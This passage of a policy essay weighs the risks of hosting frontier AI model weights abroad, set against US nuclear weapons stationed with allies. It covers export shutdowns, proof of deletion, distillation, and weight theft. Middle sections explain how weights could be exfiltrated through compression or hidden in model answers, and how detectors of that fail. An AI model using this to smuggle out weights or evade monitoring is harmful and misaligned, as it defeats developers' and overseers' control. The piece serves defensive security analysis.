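The order depended on the user's nationality, which is its most important feature for a country hosting weights. A Canadian working in California needed a licence, no matter how close she was to the servers. A host country would not have been exempt just because the weights were on its soil.

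### Which allies lost access

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the order shut out cyber defenders in partner countries and restricted foreign AI safety institutes. One such body, Britain's AI Security Institute, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026).

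It is less clear what the European Union lost. Chatham House says the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes officials who said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had yet to agree terms. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that a meeting about access was still due on 18 June, six days after the order. On this evidence, ENISA never had working access and lost only the prospect of it.

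The restrictions ended in stages. In a second letter on 26 June, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners, all American, to use Mythos 5. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

By then Anthropic had added a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for tests. Commerce can still withdraw access, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

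Allied institutions did not regain full access. The European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos in early July. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's institute to test, although similar American organisations received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the *Financial Times*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites Bloomberg as saying that ENISA did not have the new model either. The June controls were no longer in force by then, so allies could also lose access through a company's decision.

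### Proving that the weights are gone

As far as is publicly known, nobody in Washington can switch off a bomb at Volkel the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But Anthropic stopped only the service. The weights still existed, so the model could return within a day of the controls ending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their clouds, but Anthropic did not mention deleting copies in its statements. There was little reason to delete them, since the companies were friendly and the interruption was short. After a break with a host government, the copies left in its country would be the main concern.

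Even a remote shutdown might fail at a hosted site. Turkey put pressure on Incirlik by cutting its power, but a government that wanted to keep a model running would leave the power on and cut the network to block the shutdown command. Keys that expire unless renewed are meant for this situation, but they work only if the machines still run the software that enforces them.

The developer would then want proof of deletion. It is possible to prove that one particular machine no longer holds the weights. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a method for small devices, which in principle would work for a server as follows:

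1. The developer sends the server enough random data to fill all of its storage.
2. It then sends a new random key and asks for a short fingerprint of the data, calculated with that key.
3. The server can calculate the right fingerprint only if it has kept all the data. Random data cannot be compressed, so no room remains for the weights.

The key has to come last, because otherwise the server could calculate the fingerprint as the data arrived and throw the data away. For a server with 30 terabytes of storage and a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the first step would take nearly seven hours. The developer must also be sure that no other machine is helping the server and know exactly how much storage it has, since a hidden drive the size of a matchbox would defeat the test.

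No test of this kind can prove that no other copy exists. A host that had copied the weights elsewhere a month earlier could wipe every server and still pass. Quantum information, unlike an ordinary file, cannot be copied unnoticed, and in 2020 the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed how someone holding a message encrypted in quantum states could prove that they had deleted it. This does not help with weights, because ordinary chips must read them as ordinary numbers.

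The developer can still collect evidence that the weights were unlikely to have been copied. It can record the serial number of every drive, watch staff destroy the drives, and check that the site never sent out enough data to contain the model. These records are useful when the host has cooperated throughout, but they are least convincing after a seizure, when the host may have had days alone with the machines.

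The United States can check the serial numbers of its bombs, fly them home and have its laboratories confirm that they are genuine and complete, after which the host has none. A developer that leaves a country on bad terms should assume that a copy of the weights may remain there, and should consider this risk when deciding which models to send.

### Recall as a reason to build at home

An effective power to recall weights also gives other countries a reason to avoid depending on them. RUSI sees signs of a push for national models in a European package on technological sovereignty and in a British coalition that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The coalition includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK.

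This push began before the order. Earlier in June, the European Commission had published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to keep foreign states from controlling the EU's access to important AI. The order strengthened the case. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, describe a Commission plan of 7 July acknowledging that the availability of frontier AI often depends on opaque processes. Asked about dependence in Britain's House of Lords, a minister talked of building technologies "that no one else can do without" (Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). Such technologies would give Britain something to bargain with, but it would still depend on foreign models.

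Building a frontier model is much harder than announcing one. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* considers full technological sovereignty unachievable and expects Europe to keep American systems for commercial work while moving national security data to its own. A quicker alternative is to download open weights, which Washington cannot switch off. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does.

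Removing the American bombs from Turkey in 2019 would have carried a similar risk. A month before the reports of evacuation planning, President Erdoğan had said he could not accept that other countries had nuclear missiles while Turkey was not allowed them. Removal would have reduced one danger but given him another argument for a Turkish weapon. He would still have needed many years to build one, whereas a government that loses access to a closed model can have a weaker open one running within days.

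The United States could reduce the incentive by limiting its own power. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls rather than simply have them imposed.

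Washington would hardly promise to keep a dangerous model running, so the agreement would need an exception for serious danger. That exception would have allowed the June shutdown, which was apparently ordered because of a dangerous flaw, unless the agreement also said who decides whether a danger is serious. Britain's AI Security Institute could plausibly have served as a second judge in June, because it had already tested Fable 5's safeguards. It could not have done so for Mythos 5.1, which it did not receive before release.

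## What changes when the guarded thing can be copied

A developer that leaves a hostile host cannot be sure that no copies of the weights remain there. Even during normal operation, it cannot be sure that nobody has copied them. When the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads in 2007, it discovered the mistake within 36 hours because the warheads had turned up at the wrong base. Counting servers would not reveal that someone had copied the weights, because every server would still be in place.

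An intact seal on a server shows only that nobody has opened the case; someone may still have copied the weights over the network. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, favour hiding a mark in the weights themselves so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy, and they found this method inexpensive and reasonably robust. The mark helps only if the owner can examine the copy, which a spy agency running a stolen model in its own building would not allow.

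### One theft, any number of copies

A thief who took one bomb from Kleine Brogel could use it once, and the United States would still have about 99 others in Europe. If he stole a model's weights instead, he could copy them in minutes, run as many copies as he had machines for, and post the file online. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that once weights are public, people can copy and pass them on indefinitely. The paper discusses models that developers publish on purpose, but the same would apply to a closed model published by a thief.

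Copying changes the risk of using many sites. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1% chance of a successful theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is roughly 10%, whether the sites hold bombs or copies of the same model. With bombs, the owner would lose some but almost certainly not all of them, whereas a single theft of the model gives the thief the whole model.

Copying does favour the defender in one way, because half of a model's weights is worth very little without the rest, whereas a thief who takes half of an arsenal still has weapons. A developer that interrupts a theft partway through therefore prevents most of the harm, so the time it takes to copy the weights matters a great deal.

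### Limiting how fast data can leave

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is 8 × 10^12 bits. Dividing this by the connection speed gives the time a thief needs to copy it. The last column assumes the thief first compresses the file to a seventh of its size.

| Outgoing speed | Whole file | Compressed file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits a second | 800 seconds | 2 minutes |
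| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 13 days |

Brown and colleagues report that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. In their main test, they compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and it lost little accuracy after some retraining. They have some evidence that larger models compress more easily, but the compression figure for a frontier model is a guess.

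A developer can use the same arithmetic to protect its weights. A 700-word answer takes up about four kilobytes, so the weights are roughly 250 million times as large. The developer can therefore limit outgoing bandwidth so that answers get through but copying the weights out would take too long to be useful. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, along with other protections for Claude Opus 4. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. It also recommends reducing the amount of data that has to be sent out, for example by discarding the working text a model writes before its answer.

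A slow connection also gives the developer more chances to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 5%, a thief who needs 93 days has less than a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed, but one who needs 13 days has about a 50% chance. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief would probably finish before anyone checked. The formula overstates the developer's chances, though, because it treats each day as an independent chance of detection, when monitoring that cannot detect a particular method on the first day will probably still miss it on the ninetieth.

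The limit on outgoing data is hardest to apply at the sites where it would matter most. A data centre with 100,000 chips could run about 6,000 copies of the trillion-weight model. Suppose each copy produces 1,000 fragments of text a second across all its users, at four bytes a fragment. The site would then send out 192 megabits a second in normal use, and under a cap at that level someone could send out all the weights in under 12 hours.

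Capping each copy separately would be much tighter. At one copy's share, 32 kilobits a second, sending the file would take about eight years. To finish sooner, a thief would have to control thousands of machines at once and have each send a small piece. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, treat such an attack as the case in which a theft ends before people can respond. A theft that takes days or weeks gives security staff time to step in, and if it takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the end.

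A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Taking a one-terabyte drive out of the building in an hour is equivalent to sending data at 2.2 gigabits a second. Brown and colleagues exclude this route from their estimates by assuming that the thief has no physical access, which is reasonable for a hacker but not for a host government.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

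A thief who has taken over the machines could also hide the weights in normal traffic by slightly altering the model's answers, so that an accomplice posing as a customer can decode the weights from them. Filters that look for strange text would miss a careful attempt. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers against the model itself.

A model generates each fragment of text partly at random, but a number called a seed determines the random choices. A second, trusted machine with the same weights, question and seed can compute which fragment the model should have produced. Rounding differences between machines sometimes change the result even without tampering, and the thief can hide information only within that variation. The second machine also has to be inside the enclave, because it needs its own copy of the weights.

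On a model with 30 billion weights, this check reduced the usable hidden channel to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. (They write "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the sum works only with gigabytes.)

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) gives a later method that lets a developer run the check after every answer without false alarms piling up. In trials on four models, it quickly caught every thief who did not know the seed. But some who knew it and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per fragment went undetected over 250 answers.

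At 0.03 bits a fragment, all 6,000 copies at the large site would together need about 17 months to send out the weights, or two to three months if the thief compressed them. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 9,000 fragments, about the length of a long magazine article. A thief who had already stolen an encrypted drive would need only that key to read the weights, so the developer has to guard its encrypted copies too.

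### Chips and fissile material

Stolen weights still need chips to run, whereas a stolen bomb already contains its uranium and plutonium. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that chips are easier to control than algorithms or know-how because they are physical and come from a narrow supply chain. Researchers have compared chips with uranium for similar reasons.

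The nuclear comparison works well for training. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips or more, and few countries have that many in one place. Similarly, the hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is producing the fissile material.

Restricting access to chips works much less well against someone who steals a model, because the model is already trained. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could run a trillion-weight model. They cost roughly half a million dollars, and a thief without the money could rent them by the hour. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips begins to apply at about 760 H100s, enough to run 47 copies of the model.

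Owning AI chips is also less suspicious than owning plutonium. An inspector who found 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb, would have cause for alarm because very few organisations have an ordinary reason to hold it. The same inspector would learn almost nothing from finding 16 AI chips, since thousands of companies have an ordinary reason to use that many.

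The need for chips mainly limits the scale of what a thief can do with stolen weights. One copy is enough for someone who wants help designing a weapon, but a government that wants tens of thousands of copies searching foreign networks for flaws needs a large data centre, and export controls could hold it back. The thieves best able to defeat RAND's higher security levels are leading states, which already have such data centres, so a shortage of chips would do least to stop them.

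A thief would also need skilled operators. Free software can run most published models, but someone who stole a closed model with an unusual design would lack the software built to serve it. A small criminal group might never get the model working, but a national laboratory probably would, and it could study the weights for clues to the design.

### A lead measured in months

The commercial value of a model, unlike the power of a bomb, depends on what other countries build. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's combined index of test results, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Özcan and colleagues cite Epoch's 2024 estimate, which ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

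If a comparable model becomes free to download four months after release, a thief who began copying the weights on release day through a 1-megabit connection would finish about one month before the free download appeared. A cap on outgoing data could therefore protect most of a model's commercial value, even though theft would still be possible.

The four-month figure is an average, and the gap is wider for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post describes its data as imperfect and acknowledges that private testers may sometimes run open models through services that degrade them, which would make the gap look too wide.

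The figure also does not apply to unreleased models, because it measures the lag from release. A thief who took an unreleased model would have a longer lead. This is a reason to keep new weights out of a hosted site until launch day.

More importantly, the lag measures only competitive advantage, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. Open models might reach the same level, but that wouldn't make anyone safer. If developers removed the dangerous knowledge from open models before release, the stolen copy could remain the best source of it for years.

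### Learning from the answers

A customer can also gain some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but their terms generally forbid customers from using distillation to build a competitor.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic has an interest in the story because it competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls, but its account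 gives specific numbers and methods.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. They were more careful about the state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

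The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, data and model design.

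Distillation is a limited way to steal a model because the student usually performs worse than the teacher, and training it still takes chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at blocking distillation. If he is right, Epoch's four-month lag could grow.

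Dangerous abilities may be harder to copy through distillation than useful ones. A student model learns only from its teacher's answers, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that the teacher's refusals would limit the copying of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If both are true, the student would have weaker safeguards than its teacher but also less knowledge of weapons. Refusals would protect less in a field like cybersecurity, where much of the dangerous knowledge is also useful for ordinary programming.

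Defences against copying weights do little to stop distillation. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained four kilobytes of answer, they would total 64 gigabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection could carry in six days. *DistillGuard* (2026) explains that a provider cannot tell a distillation query from a legitimate one. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across many accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill. The American agencies suggest that providers also quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that every mistake would give an innocent customer worse answers without their knowledge. A host would be unlikely to want its hospitals exposed to that risk.

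Distillation has no close nuclear counterpart. An ally's pilots can practise with a dummy B61 for years without learning how to build a real one. The nearest equivalent is probably analysing the fallout from another country's nuclear test, which can reveal clues to the design but doesn't produce a working weapon.

Training a copy on a model's answers is the threat that depends least on where the weights are, since a company in Shanghai can question a model in Virginia through the same intermediaries it would use for one in Abu Dhabi. Hosting abroad would matter if a local company resold the service and could read the answers as they passed through. The reseller could then build a training set from other people's questions without opening any fraudulent accounts. To prevent this, the developer would need to encrypt the traffic all the way from the enclave to the customer, or choose a different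 reseller.

### Whether to host dangerous models at all

The simplest way to protect a dangerous model is to keep its weights at home and serve foreign customers over the network. A developer that hosts the weights abroad takes on a permanent risk, because it can never recall a stolen copy. It can get some of the benefits of foreign hosting, such as access to local electricity, by running less dangerous models there.

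Egan recommends a similar division for computing power. She wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, and names Britain and Australia as possible frontier partners. Other countries would get large amounts of computing power below the frontier. Her proposal is mainly about who can train the next model, but the reasoning also applies to finished weights, since a partner that holds a copy does not need to train its own model.

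She is just as worried about refusing too much. Heavy restrictions can alienate allies and encourage them to look for other suppliers, and China has put close to $100 billion into a state fund for its chip industry. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) argues for the Gulf deals on similar grounds, because they tie the region's data centres to American technology instead of Chinese and give Washington a chance to write security conditions into them. He warns that without proper oversight they could end up American in name only.

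His comparison of four deals, as they stood in October 2025, shows how much the conditions vary.

| Deal | Who runs the AI systems | Who controls the building | Specific security agreement made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and G42, Emirates | Microsoft | G42 | Yes, though not its text |
| Stargate UAE | American companies, as planned | G42 | No, only a general framework between the two governments |
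| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Amazon runs the cloud, Humain its own models | Not disclosed | No |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | No |

The Microsoft agreement comes closest to American custody. It provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Microsoft has also considered a "vault-within-a-vault" that would isolate the chips and weights from the rest of G42's site, much like an American-run enclave. At the other extreme, an American developer that put its weights in Humain's own data centres would be relying on a Saudi state-owned company.

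A NATO ally that was refused American nuclear weapons could hardly have got them from the Soviet Union instead, but a country that cannot host an American model can download a Chinese one the same day. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Such a model may be good enough for a ministry that wants to keep its data in the country.

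The risk that a refused host would turn to a Chinese model is a good reason to host ordinary models abroad, but a weak reason to host the most dangerous ones. If Abu Dhabi chose a Chinese model, American companies would lose customers and Washington would lose influence. They might regain both later, but nobody could recover stolen weights. The Chinese model would also be several months behind in the skills that made the American one dangerous, so the host could not get the same capability from it. And the host could still use the newest American model remotely.

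A developer could reduce the risk by waiting to host a model abroad until open models had matched its dangerous skills. On Epoch's figures, the wait would be about four months for general ability and six or seven for cyber. Stealing the weights would then give a thief little beyond what anyone could download. But the hosted model would also offer the customer little more than a free one, apart from support and reliability. Hosts that wanted frontier models on their own soil would still be asking for the ones that are least safe to send.
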